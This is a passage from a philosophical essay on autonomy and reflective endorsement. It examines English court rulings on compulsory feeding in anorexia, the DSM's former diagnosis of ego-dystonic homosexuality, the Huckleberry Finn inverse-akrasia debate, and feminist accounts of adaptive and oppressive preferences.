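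Arbuthnot concluded that the 2023 orders had "laid an impossible burden on her", because they made Patricia's survival depend on consent that her anorexia prevented her from giving. Arbuthnot agreed that by respecting Patricia's autonomy the court had let the illness "call the shots". A psychiatrist called by the family went further, attributing the refusal to values from outside Patricia's "authentic self". Arbuthnot was more cautious about this claim, because Patricia had been ill since she was ten and had never had values that were not enmeshed with anorexia, so the court could not look to the values of an earlier, healthy adult self.

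The judgment therefore rests on Patricia's wish to live, the nearness of death and the failure of the previous approach, not on a finding about which values were really hers. Even so, Arbuthnot called the balance of harm and benefit "nearly equal". She did not order anyone to force-feed Patricia, and left the choice of treatment to whichever unit admitted her.

The judge accepted the professional witnesses' view that anorexia drove Patricia's opposition to compulsory treatment, but this part of the reasoning is open to doubt. People without anorexia would also dread being held down and fed through a tube, especially if it had happened to them before. Patricia said she objected to the restraint and the trauma, not the calories. The judge did not believe her, because she was also unable to eat enough when nobody was forcing her. That shows she feared gaining weight, but it doesn't show that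 her fear of restraint was a symptom too.

The clinicians disagreed. Several who had treated Patricia for years thought forced feeding would not help her. In 2023 the independent expert put the chance of lasting improvement below 5%, but by 2025 he wanted compulsory treatment available as a fallback. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does a Court of Protection order do more harm than good?* finds that the case shows "deep and insufficiently understood splits" in how clinicians respond to anorexia.

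### When capacity makes no difference

In September 2025 a specialist unit admitted Patricia and detained her under the Mental Health Act 1983. From 1 July 2026 the unit fed her entirely by tube, twice a day, with restraint and sedation. She was still willing to eat and drink, and said she was not against treatment in principle. She objected to what she called a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding. She asked the Court of Protection to rule that she had capacity to decide how she received nutrition, and that further forced feeding would be against her best interests and breach her human rights.

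Mr Justice Peel (2026), in *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)*, dismissed the application on 23 July, holding that the court had no power to intervene. He said there was reason to believe Patricia lacked capacity but made no final ruling on it. He also did not decide whether the feeding was good for her.

Under the Mental Health Act, doctors can have a patient detained if her mental disorder makes hospital treatment appropriate, she needs it for her own health or safety or to protect others, she cannot get it without detention, and suitable treatment is available. Section 63 then lets the clinician in charge treat the disorder without her consent. The courts have accepted since 1995 that this includes tube feeding for anorexia. As Peel states, section 63 applies whether or not the patient has capacity, unlike the Mental Capacity Act.

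Patricia's lawyer argued that the court could still declare forced feeding against her interests, since this would not authorise any treatment. Peel replied that treatment and non-treatment are "two sides of the same coin". The Mental Capacity Act excludes treatment that the Mental Health Act regulates, and he thought that if the court could forbid such treatment, it would be making the clinicians' decisions for them.

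Patricia would have gained little by proving she had capacity. The Court of Protection would have had no further role, but the hospital could have continued treating her under section 63 of the Mental Health Act. She could still have sought judicial review or brought a human rights claim. She had complained that the hospital refused to obtain a second opinion, which the Act requires for some treatments, including medication that continues beyond three months without consent, but not for tube feeding under section 63.

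Under English law, a patient who endorses her refusal, understands its consequences and could act otherwise may still have to accept treatment for a mental disorder, although she could refuse surgery "for no reason at all". Scottish law is closer to the rule for surgery, since it allows compulsory treatment only if the disorder impairs the patient's ability to make decisions about treatment. Tan and colleagues thought the English approach, which is based on risk, suited the psychiatrists they surveyed, most of whom seemed to support compulsion to protect patients, not because patients had lost the ability to decide.

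### A refusal that prevailed without capacity

A month before the court lifted Patricia's orders, another judge, Mr Justice McKendrick (2025), reached what looks like the opposite result in *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF*. FF, a woman in her thirties, was diagnosed in 2009 and had been through years of force-feeding. The judge recorded that she thought of food, fluids and medication as poison and compared force-feeding to rape. She was drinking supplements only because staff would otherwise use force.

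Everyone agreed that FF lacked capacity because she could not weigh up and use information about her options. Her clinicians had identified three. They could feed her by force until she reached a healthy weight, which would take about a year and need seven people to restrain her up to three times a day. They could carry on as they were. Or they could stop forcing treatment on her but keep offering it, knowing that she would probably deteriorate and might die.

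The hospital trust asked the court to approve ending the use of force on FF. Her father, an independent psychiatrist and the Official Solicitor, who represented her, all supported this. According to Mental Health Law Online's summary, *Case (Non-forcible treatment of anorexia)*, the judge held that treatment was in FF's best interests but that force, or the threat of it, was not, because it was futile as a treatment for her anorexia and highly burdensome. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *No more force (or threat of force) to compel feeding of woman* (2025) describes the ceiling of care under the new plan as "the point of her refusal".

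FF's refusal prevailed although nobody claimed that she endorsed it on reflection. The nurse in charge of her care, who had known her for 15 years, said that FF sought out coercion while fiercely resisting it. The decision was based on how force affected her and how little it achieved. A refusal can therefore give doctors a reason to stop even when it is not autonomous, because being overpowered is terrible for the patient whether or not she has capacity.

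The law treated both women as unable to decide, and both hated forced feeding. The facts differed, because Patricia's judge still saw some chance that treatment would save her, while FF's clinicians had given up hope that force would help. But the clinicians' wishes differed too. FF's clinicians wanted to stop and went to court for approval, while in 2026 Patricia's wanted to continue. Peel confirmed that when a detained patient and her clinicians disagree about treatment for her disorder, the clinicians' view prevails unless she can challenge it by another legal route.

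### Does refusing show that a patient cannot decide?

Critics suspect that capacity assessments in anorexia are circular, because the assessor takes the patient's refusal as a symptom and then takes the symptom as proof that she was unable to refuse. Yager and colleagues call it a form of bias to question a patient's capacity only when she disagrees with her doctor. They argue that if doctors trust her to choose between two treatments, it is odd to say that she cannot choose comfort care instead.

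Some of the expert evidence about Patricia is open to this charge. The independent psychiatrist said that some patients' resistance to gaining weight is rooted in their disorder and is "hence" evidence that they lack capacity. By itself, that inference would mean that these patients could never competently refuse treatment. Takimoto recommends counting values caused by anorexia as a sign of incapacity, partly because doctors would then avoid the dilemma of a capable patient who refuses to be saved, but they would avoid it only by reclassifying her as incapable. Takimoto also acknowledges that the survey could not show whether doctors first found the patient incapable or first decided that she needed treatment.

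The reply is that assessors can have evidence besides the refusal itself. *First, do no harm*, a response to a proposal about when doctors should let patients with anorexia stop treatment, points out that patients are often good at listing risks and benefits but fail to see how these apply to them. Patricia told the court that she had come a long way since 2023, but she was in fact much closer to death. FF believed that staff could pass calories to her through their hands. Beliefs like these would cast doubt on a woman's capacity even if she had agreed to everything her doctors proposed.

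This rebuts the charge where such evidence exists. It also lets assessors check themselves by asking whether they would have reached the same finding if the patient had said yes. In practice they seldom need to, because few people test the capacity of a patient who consents. Doctors can justify examining refusals more closely, since a mistaken refusal may be fatal. But closer examination is only fair if the patient could pass it, and Arbuthnot accepted that some people with anorexia have capacity.

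A conflict among the patient's own aims is also independent evidence. Patricia's wish to live counted against her refusal. Similarly, *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports an argument that people who do not want to die, but do not see their death as imminent, lack full capacity to refuse treatment. However, relying on such conflicts has the same drawback as Pugh's test of coherence, because the objection would not apply to an equally ill woman who no longer wanted to live.

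Yager and colleagues would let a small group of patients over 30 stop treatment if they have already had good care, have capacity, and say clearly and repeatedly, in keeping with their values, that they accept death. Patients who waver do not qualify. This consistency requirement protects patients like Patricia from being abandoned to a refusal they only half mean. But it too is easier to meet for a patient whose illness has left her with nothing else she wants.

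## Can reflection reject a desire that is harmless or good?

People can disown desires that harm nobody, just as a patient with anorexia may stand by a desire that is killing her. A viewer may be embarrassed to love soap operas, for example. More seriously, many gay men and lesbians in the twentieth century wished they were not attracted to their own sex. From 1973 to 1987, American psychiatrists used that wish to decide which of them had a mental disorder.

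### A diagnosis based on rejection

The American Psychiatric Association lists mental disorders in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, or DSM. The first edition, in 1952, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions mostly from their own patients. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists mostly ignored such research until gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

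The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer set out the case for change in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). He held that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or goes with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well. He argued that if failing to live as society thinks best were enough for a diagnosis, psychiatrists would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and religious fanaticism as disorders.

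Opponents considered homosexuality a disturbance of sexual development, and feared that removing it from the manual would discourage people from seeking treatment they needed. When activists insisted they were well, opponents thought they were being defensive. This is the same reasoning that critics see in some capacity assessments, where the assessor takes a patient's disagreement as a symptom.

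Spitzer proposed a compromise in which homosexuality would no longer be a disorder, but the manual would include "sexual orientation disturbance" for people attracted to their own sex who were disturbed by this, in conflict with it or wanted to change it. The association's trustees approved the change in December 1973. Time's *An Instant Cure* reports that Charles Socarides, who organised a petition for a referendum, called the ruling "the medical hoax of the century". The members upheld it in 1974 by 5,854 votes to 3,810. The New York Times explained that, under the new position, homosexuality "needs to be treated only if the individual wants to change". Two men with the same attraction could therefore be diagnosed differently because one of them disowned it.

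Critics complained that this was discriminatory, since heterosexual people distressed by their desires received no diagnosis. In the third edition of the manual, the American Psychiatric Association (1980) replaced the category with "ego-dystonic homosexuality". To qualify, a person had to want to become more attracted to the other sex, and to state explicitly that their attraction to their own sex was unwanted and a persistent source of distress. Clinicians were supposed to avoid the diagnosis if the wish to change might be a temporary difficulty in adjusting to a new awareness of that attraction. The diagnosis came fairly close to a test of reflective endorsement, because it required an explicit and lasting rejection, though it did not require the person to have thought that rejection through.

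The DSM-III diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality, which applied to people distressed by their homosexuality, was a compromise. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), Spitzer argued that the two sides disagreed about the value of heterosexuality rather than about any fact concerning homosexuality. Critics replied that being unhappy about a trait does not make it a disorder. They asked whether people of colour unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, should count as mentally ill.

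The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987, although until 2013 it kept "persistent and marked distress" about sexual orientation as an example within a broader category. The American Psychological Association (1987), which represents psychologists, also passed a resolution opposing the diagnosis. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in 1990 but added "ego-dystonic sexual orientation", a diagnosis that in theory a heterosexual person could also receive. The eleventh edition, which member states approved in 2019 and which took effect in 2022, removed it.

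### Did stigma produce the rejection?

Spitzer had a reasonable motive for the compromise. Some people were deeply unhappy about their orientation and wanted help, and he thought their distress was a psychiatric condition whatever its cause. But a conflict between a desire and a judgement does not show which of the two should change. In 1973 he allowed that treatment might help a man either accept his attraction or change it. The 1980 criteria, however, covered only people who wanted to become more heterosexual. Drescher argues that such diagnoses lent legitimacy to conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's orientation.

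There was little evidence that such therapy worked. *Queer Diagnoses* (2009) describes a study of 106 gay men in psychoanalysis in which the researchers claimed to have cured 27%. When challenged a decade later, they could not produce one of these men. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* gives the reasons a World Health Organization working group had for deleting the category. The group found no evidence-based treatment for it, and recommended that clinicians treat any depression or anxiety as they would in anyone else and offer counselling to people who had no disorder.

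The group also disputed where the distress came from. Gay, lesbian and bisexual people often report more distress than heterosexual people, but researchers have firmly linked the difference to rejection and discrimination. Under the ICD's rules, conflict with society is not a mental disorder unless the person also has some dysfunction. The group pointed out that poverty and physical illness also carry stigma, yet people who are distressed by them and wish to be rid of them do not get an ego-dystonic diagnosis. Spitzer knew of this argument. Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019) quotes his 1981 remark that many people believed nobody would be distressed by being gay if society did not discriminate.

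The 1980 manual itself named society's hostility as a cause. Miranda (1984), in *Evaluation of Ego-dystonic Homosexuality*, explains that people were thought to be predisposed to the condition if they had internalised negative attitudes to homosexuality, and that fearing other people's attitudes was not enough. This is a good distinction. A teacher who wants to be heterosexual only because he would otherwise lose his job objects to the consequences of his attraction, and wouldn't mind it in a more tolerant town. But if he has learned to find gay men disgusting and then realises that he is one, he objects to the attraction itself.

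Surveys often failed to separate these attitudes. In two studies from the 1970s, about 20% of gay men and 8% of lesbians said they would take a "magic pill" to become heterosexual, but some of them may only have wanted an easier life. Miranda tested the diagnosis more directly with 142 gay men and lesbians in therapy and 48 recruited through university organisations. Its defining features were uncommon in both groups, and no more common among those in therapy. People with these features did not reliably have worse emotional adjustment. Those who worried about living a gay life did, which fits the view that social pressure caused much of the harm. The samples probably missed many people who rejected their orientation most strongly, since they would have been reluctant to tell a therapist or join a university group.

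Miranda also found that internalised hostility was not the only predisposing factor, and stigma is unlikely to explain every case. A devout man who believes that sex between men is sinful might want to lose his attraction to men even if nobody around him minded it. He learned this belief from other people, but that alone does not make it less his. On many procedural accounts, his rejection of the attraction could be fully his own. The attraction would still harm nobody, so even an autonomous rejection is poor evidence that a desire is harmful.

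### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Reflection can also condemn a good motive. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy, is travelling by raft with Jim, who has escaped slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft. When Jim talks excitedly about being free and rescuing his wife and children, Huck's conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, cannot get the words out, and says that the man is white. He concludes that he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit" and has done wrong.

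Frankfurt's early theory awkwardly implies that Huck protects Jim against his own will. Huck wants to be moved by his desire to do his duty, but his concern for Jim defeats it, just as the unwilling addict's craving defeats the desire he wants to act on. Watson's theory doesn't obviously do better, because Watson sides with people against their conscience only when their judgement has rejected it, and Huck still agrees with his conscience.

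*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) describes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's reading, in which Huck's sympathy wins out over a bad morality. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles, but not that they should always follow them. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She argues that during the journey he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever thinking about it, and that he deserves praise because he acts on what he has seen.

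Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call Huck's behaviour inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and it is inverse when the person thereby does the right thing. They use it to argue against theories that hold people accountable only for what comes from a "Real Self", usually identified with reflective reason or second-order volitions. If the reflective part of Huck were the real Huck, he would deserve no more credit for saving Jim than for a sneeze. They propose instead that people deserve praise or blame according to how well the motives behind an action are integrated into their whole personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires.

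The example is a strong objection to identifying people with their considered judgements, but it has more limited implications for autonomy. Arpaly and Schroeder are explaining praise, and someone can deserve praise for an act without governing himself in doing it. Huck tried to do one thing and did another, which is not much like self-government. Integration would also be an unreliable test of autonomy, for the reason Gough gives against coherence. A desire for thinness that has reshaped everything else a woman cares about would be well integrated.

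Clarke thinks philosophers have misread the novel. Near its end, slave hunters have captured Jim and locked him in a cabin. Huck could easily free him, but instead goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer's scheme to stage an elaborate escape like those in adventure stories. For three weeks the boys fill the cabin with rats and snakes for their own amusement. They hide a piece of brass in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck remarks only on how well it worked. Clarke doubts that a boy who behaves like this has really come to see Jim as a person. Even on the raft, Huck feels sorry for the stranger who owns Jim's children, but not for the children.

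If Clarke is right, Huck's feelings are no more reliable than his conscience, because slave-owning society has shaped both. Huck also has the means to question that society's rules, since he strongly disapproves of selling family members away from each other. But after lying to the slave hunters, he gives up on moral questions and resolves to do whatever comes "handiest at the time". Clarke concludes that Huck needed to deliberate more, so a defender of reflective endorsement can say that Huck's judgement shows the danger of stopping too early. This is a fair reply, but it changes the test from what Huck thinks when he considers the matter to what he would think if he considered it better.

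### Where do observers see the true self?

Readers who admire Huck tend to feel that the boy who protects Jim is the real Huck. This feeling is supported by the views that *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* calls "anti-reflectivist", on which people's real selves consist of what they truly care about, whether or not they endorse it or are even aware of it. Readers may instead feel this way because they approve of what Huck did.

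The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe raised the possibility that reflection can reject a harmless or good desire, using the real case of Mark Pierpont, who urged other gay Christians to resist their attraction to their own sex while struggling with his own. Knobe, quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), thought people would disagree about whether the attraction or the resistance to it reflected the true Pierpont, depending on whether they considered a gay life valuable.

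George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, participants read about people who had changed morally for better or worse, and judged that the new behaviour reflected the person's true self more when the change was an improvement. In the second, participants with different moral values tended to see the true self in the changes they themselves approved of.

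The third experiment used a man like Pierpont, whose attraction to men conflicted with his religious convictions. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. That might have been because liberals trust feelings more than beliefs, so other participants read about a man with the opposite conflict, who believed that homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. In this version too, participants' answers depended partly on whether they approved of the feeling or the belief.

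Lee and Feldman repeated the first two experiments in 2025, and FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, part of a public record of replications, lists the result as a success. In the original first experiment, the moral direction of the change accounted for about 39% of the relevant variation in people's answers (margin of error 25% to 51%). In the replication it accounted for 20% (16% to 23%), so the effect seems real but smaller than it first appeared. The replication did not include the man torn between attraction and faith. Some of the original researchers and their colleagues have also found the general pattern in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and among Americans with a low opinion of human nature.

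In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker summarise the theory behind these studies. Observers usually trace an action they think is good to who the person is deep down, and an action they think is bad to something more external. There are two ways to understand this tendency.

The effect of moral approval on judgments about the true self may be a bias. Suppose a man's true self is a psychological fact about him, such as which of his motives is most deeply rooted. In the third experiment, liberals and conservatives read the same few sentences about the man, which didn't settle that fact. If the two groups still gave different answers, at least one went beyond the evidence. Related experiments suggest that moral approval also affects whether observers think someone is happy or weak-willed, and these look more like questions of fact.

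Alternatively, the concept of a true self may be partly moral, as Knobe suggested. People could then disagree about Pierpont without misreading him, because they would be disagreeing about whether a gay life is good. This better explains why people answer so confidently when they know so little about the person. But it also means that nobody can defend Pierpont's attraction by saying that it belongs to his true self, since they would first have to show that it is good.

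Whichever is right, observers' opinions about someone's true self are not independent evidence that a desire is harmless or good. The blogger Noah Millman, whom The Dish also quotes, avoids the problem by describing the real Pierpont as the one in conflict, since the desires and the repression "both come from him". That description is less comforting than the others, but it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of gay relationships.

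The experiments also cast doubt on part of the case for Huck. Arpaly considers his racism shallow and his concern for Jim deep, but his conduct in the last part of the novel doesn't suggest that the racism was shallow. A boy brought up by abolitionists might sincerely believe that he ought to hide a fugitive, yet turn the man away out of a revulsion he is ashamed of. Like Huck, he would be acting on a feeling against his considered judgement, but few readers would say that the revulsion was his real self and his belief in equality superficial. If readers identify Huck with his feeling and the other boy with his belief, they probably do so because those are the better motives.

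### Speaking for a patient's real wishes

Clinicians and judges sometimes claim to know what a patient really wants. Most of the psychiatrists in the survey by Tan and colleagues doubted that refusals of treatment for anorexia fully reflect patients' true wishes, and the family's psychiatrist said much the same about Patricia. People who think recovery is good would be inclined to say this even without evidence. A psychiatrist who has known a patient for ten years has much more evidence than the participants in the experiments, who judged strangers from brief descriptions. But long acquaintance does not remove the inclination, and a doctor's authority makes it harder for the patient to object.

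Psychoanalysts once claimed to know what gay patients really wanted. Drescher describes Sandor Rado's influential theory that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that gay people had a "phobic" avoidance of the other sex, caused by inadequate parenting. An analyst who accepted this could tell a contented gay man that he was really heterosexual but afraid of women. The analyst could then treat the patient's agreement as confirmation of the theory and attribute any disagreement to the fear.

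Anorexia kills people and homosexuality does not, so this history doesn't show that psychiatrists are wrong about anorexia. But it suggests that a psychiatrist can check a claim about a patient's real wishes by asking whether the same evidence would be convincing if it pointed the other way. If a woman who has accepted treatment for years says one evening, in a panic, that she wants to stop, few doctors would conclude that this is what she really wants. They should be just as cautious about concluding that a patient who refuses treatment really wants it because she wavers once.

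A clinician can also describe both of a patient's wishes without calling one of them the real one. Arbuthnot decided Patricia's case without ruling on which values were really hers, and Patricia's lawyers could dispute the judge's reasons with evidence. They would have found it much harder to dispute a ruling about who she really was.

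## What if oppression shaped the standards by which a person reflects?

Huckleberry Finn condemned his own good impulse because he judged himself by rules he had learned from a slave-owning society. People can also learn rules that lead them to approve of what hurts them. A girl whose parents and church teach her that wives must obey their husbands may grow up, think it over and sincerely agree. But if she judges the teaching by standards she got from the same people, her agreement is weak evidence that obedience is good for her, and it may not even make the preference for obedience her own.

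Philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of adaptive preferences, which are preferences shaped by having had few options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes several examples on which feminist philosophers disagree. Much of the debate goes back to three examples: a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, a wife who always defers to her husband, and Vasanti, a woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage.

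### The fox, the wife and Vasanti

Elster used the fable of a fox who stops wanting some grapes because he cannot reach them. Wanting what one cannot have is unpleasant, and Elster thought the fox's desire changes to relieve this feeling, "behind the back" of the fox and without his choosing it. In Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), the philosopher Natalie Stoljar explains how Elster separated this from learning. A farm labourer may resist moving to the city, then work in a factory there and find that he prefers city life. His preference now fits his situation, but it rests on experience, so he would probably keep it even if he could go back. The fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

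A fox who could reflect would pass a plain endorsement test, because his adaptation has removed any conflict the test could detect. Adaptation alone does not make his preference suspect. The philosopher Donald Bruckner describes a widow who gradually stops wanting to share experiences with her late husband and starts wanting to share them with someone new. She too adapts to what is possible without deciding to, and few people would deny that the new wish is hers.

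Thomas Hill introduced the example of the Deferential Wife in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to another city when he is offered a better job there, and counts her own friendships as unimportant. He does not defer to her on other matters in return. She "tends not to form her own interests, values, and ideals", and ranks any she does form below his.

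She easily passes the plain test. The philosopher Andrea Westlund points out that she has no ambivalence, so she also seems to meet Frankfurt's later requirement of wholeheartedness.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed for a time with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the beatings were painful and bad, but she also saw them as part of "women's lot in life", which a wife had to put up with once she had left her own family and depended on a man.

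Whether Vasanti passes the reflective endorsement test depends on what she is asked to endorse. She did not approve of the beatings, but she may well have stood by her decision to stay if the alternative was living on the street. She seems to have resigned herself to the belief that women must expect such treatment, like the addict who gives up fighting his craving.

The Deferential Wife is the hardest case for theories of autonomy. On a procedural account, autonomy depends only on how she formed or reviewed her preference, so it seems her servility must count as autonomous. A substantive account allows us to deny this, but only by judging her life by values she rejects. Such an account may also give other people a reason to overrule women who already have little power.

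### Friedman's neutral account

Marilyn Friedman accepts that servility can be autonomous. On her account, people are autonomous when they act on wants they have reflectively endorsed. They can reflect through feeling and imagination as well as argument, and need not do so consciously. She considers a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman counts the woman's decision as autonomous if those beliefs are what she "really cares about". She grants that people under threat are less likely to see clearly what they care about, but she thinks some still do. The woman may foresee that staying will leave her with less control over her life, and judge that her faith matters more.

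The best argument for this view is that governing oneself is different from governing oneself well. If only people with approved aims could count as autonomous, autonomy would just mean having the right aims. Neutrality also appealed to feminists because an older ideal of autonomy had celebrated the self-made man who needs nobody. On Friedman's account, a woman who devotes herself to her family can be as autonomous as one who lives alone.

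The main difficulty is that people can reflect carefully using standards that work against them. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old college student who does well academically and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. When she considers another beauty treatment, she judges it by the idea that her worth depends on her appearance, so she approves. Benson doubts that she would object even if she learned how she acquired that idea, because it is so deeply ingrained that she would probably think she had been taught correctly.

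Friedman concedes that women who endorse subservience can pass the threshold for autonomy but are less autonomous than women who reject "autonomy-devaluing norms" altogether. This is hard to reconcile with neutrality, because if two women have reflected equally well, only what they endorse could make one less autonomous than the other.

Diana Tietjens Meyers offers a better defence by looking more closely at how people reflect. She thinks that autonomy requires skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, and that a girl's upbringing can stunt some of them. Her examples of how to develop these skills include education programmes about female genital cutting. One encouraged women to explore their feelings about sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to a different culture. Meyers does not assume that women lack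 autonomy if they conclude that tradition or marriage matters more than bodily integrity. But a woman who has imagined living differently has something to compare her upbringing with. The same exercise might help Benson's student, although nobody can say how much imagination is enough.

### Answering to others and valuing oneself

Westlund tries to explain what is wrong with the Deferential Wife without condemning what she wants. On her account, autonomous people are disposed to answer for their guiding commitments when someone challenges them. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. One is prepared to consider and respond to other people's criticisms, even if they never persuade her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The Deferential Wife almost certainly fails this test, because any reasons she gave for her deference would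 be her husband's.

This account is also easier to apply than most. Meyers, writing in Veltman and Piper's collection, points out that a doctor or social worker can ask a woman to explain a decision and see how she handles questions. They would find it much harder to learn whether she identifies with a desire, or would feel alienated from it if she examined its history. Meyers doubts that answerability is necessary for autonomy, but would accept it as sufficient when someone is considering overruling a person for her own good.

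Westlund's account probably counts too many people as autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who has fully embraced oppressive norms often has the confidence to defend them. A woman brought up to believe in wifely obedience may have an answer ready for every objection. The account could also wrongly exclude a frightened or inarticulate woman who has good reasons but cannot explain them to a stranger. Westlund replies that part of the burden falls on the person asking, who has to approach her in the right way.

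Benson suggests that autonomy also requires a sense of one's own worth. His example is an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts both him and medicine, so she concludes that she is not competent to run her own life. Her ability to reason is intact, and her conclusion is not unreasonable given what she has been told. But Benson argues that she has lost her autonomy because she no longer sees herself as fit to answer for what she does.

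Philosophers call this a weak substantive account. It requires a person to have a certain attitude toward herself but does not directly restrict what she may want. It explains how years of contempt can damage someone's self-government without impairing her ability to reason logically. It may also apply to the Deferential Wife, if she defers because she thinks she doesn't deserve a say.

But it doesn't clearly apply to Benson's own student. She may feel unattractive and still consider herself competent to answer for her conduct by the standards of the fashion industry, which she thinks are the right ones. If Benson required her to value herself by better standards, he would be moving towards a strong substantive account. The condition could also demand too much self-assurance. Catriona Mackenzie, who includes a similar condition in her own theory, acknowledges that people who never doubted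 their commitments might be "arrogant and insufferable". She replies that the attitudes need only be appropriate, and that people can have them to different degrees.

### Can oppressive norms undermine autonomy?

On a strong substantive account, some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. Hill thought that the Deferential Wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Susan Babbitt argues that deference is against the wife's objective interests. Because being inferior to men is part of who the wife takes herself to be, Babbitt thinks more information would not help and she would need something more like a conversion. These accounts give the verdict that many feminists want by treating a mistake about morality or self-interest as a failure of self-government, but someone can be wrong about either without being controlled by anyone else.

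Stoljar believes that oppressive norms can undermine autonomy, but her chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection argues from a requirement that procedural theorists already accept. This is Dworkin's procedural independence, which requires that nobody has subverted a person's reflection. Girls who grow up under oppressive norms often form their preferences through indoctrination, or without adequate exposure to alternatives. A procedural theorist can therefore say that many of these preferences are not autonomous, but only by deciding what counts as coercion and which alternatives are adequate. Stoljar argues that these are moral questions. Suppose parents tell their daughter that they will be disappointed if she studies engineering. Her choice is hard, but it begins to look forced only if they say they will throw her out. It is difficult to say where coercion begins without a view about what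 parents owe their children.

This is a strong argument against complete neutrality. It shows that a procedural theorist needs some moral assumptions about fair influence, though these are weaker than a theory of what women ought to want.

Stoljar's other argument is about the options people have. Elster wrote that if people are free to do something or not do it, necessity cannot have shaped their wish to do it. Nussbaum objected that this condition covers too many cases. A short person who gives up on professional basketball and someone with a weak voice who gives up on opera have both adapted to necessity, but neither case is troubling. Vasanti's case is troubling because she had a right to a life without violence. Stoljar concludes that people's autonomy is impaired when they adapt to options that are inadequate by moral standards. She draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a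 woman alone on an island with a fierce animal hunting her, who makes choices all day but only about how to avoid being eaten.

Elster's condition implies that if a woman could have done otherwise, necessity did not produce her preference. But if she could not have done otherwise, it doesn't follow that necessity did produce it. A woman in a village with no paid work for women might have wanted to run a household anyway. Her lack of options is unjust, but it doesn't show where her preference came from.

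*Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* challenges both sides with cases in which a woman values autonomy itself. Martin (2024) discusses an American student who appeared in violent, degrading pornography and told interviewers that the work made her feel strong and independent, that she could refuse anything, and that it had given her back her agency. Friedman's account seems to give no grounds for objection, since nobody had forced the student or denied her an education. But a substantive theorist cannot simply say that she had absorbed a taste for subordination, because the values she cited were the opposite of subordination. Martin suggests that people discover what they want partly by acting on it, and have to use whatever means their society makes available. For a young woman who wants to feel powerful, the main means available may be sexual display.

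This refinement is useful because a person can endorse a value that is her own and good while the available ways of acting on it are bad. It is less certain that it fits this student, because Martin has to assume that the films reinforced her subordination, and the student might have disagreed.

### Oshana's social conditions

Marina Oshana locates the problem outside the person's mind. She thinks people are autonomous only if they have real power over the important parts of their lives. In her view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Oshana also imagines a woman living under the Taliban who has accepted her position. The woman isn't allowed to support herself, keep custody of her children or travel without a male relative, and she faces harsh punishment if she shows independence. Oshana thinks she isn't autonomous,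 however sincerely she endorses her position. By contrast, Oshana thinks a newly released prisoner can be autonomous even while wishing to go back to prison.

On Oshana's account, if two women become submissive housewives through exactly the same reflection, the one who could leave is more autonomous. The account rightly treats the ability to leave as an important part of running one's own life. It also lets Oshana avoid claiming that oppressed women reason badly or don't know what they want.

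But Oshana describes a whole life, while the endorsement test applies to single preferences. The woman under the Taliban could have a religious faith that is entirely her own even though she has no control over where she lives. Meyers adds that some people thrive on resisting a hostile society, and it would be odd to say that a dissident who risks prison for her beliefs is not governing herself.

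Oshana's conditions also exclude a great many people. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she argues that many hotel maids, waitresses and nursing-home aides lack autonomy because they would lose their homes if they missed one pay packet, whereas most academics with secure jobs have it. This is persuasive as a complaint about low pay, but treating it as a claim about who governs themselves raises the worry that the academics might feel entitled to make decisions for the maids.

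### Khader's proposal to separate the questions

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Serene Khader (2020) argues against making fair social conditions part of what autonomy is. That would make oppressed people less autonomous than the people who dominate them, simply because they are oppressed. Since autonomy is the usual reason for letting people make their own decisions, the oppressed would have a weaker claim to make theirs. Khader quotes a collection on autonomy whose editors report that some readers have drawn this conclusion. Oshana herself says that strong paternalism is sometimes needed to preserve a person's autonomy.

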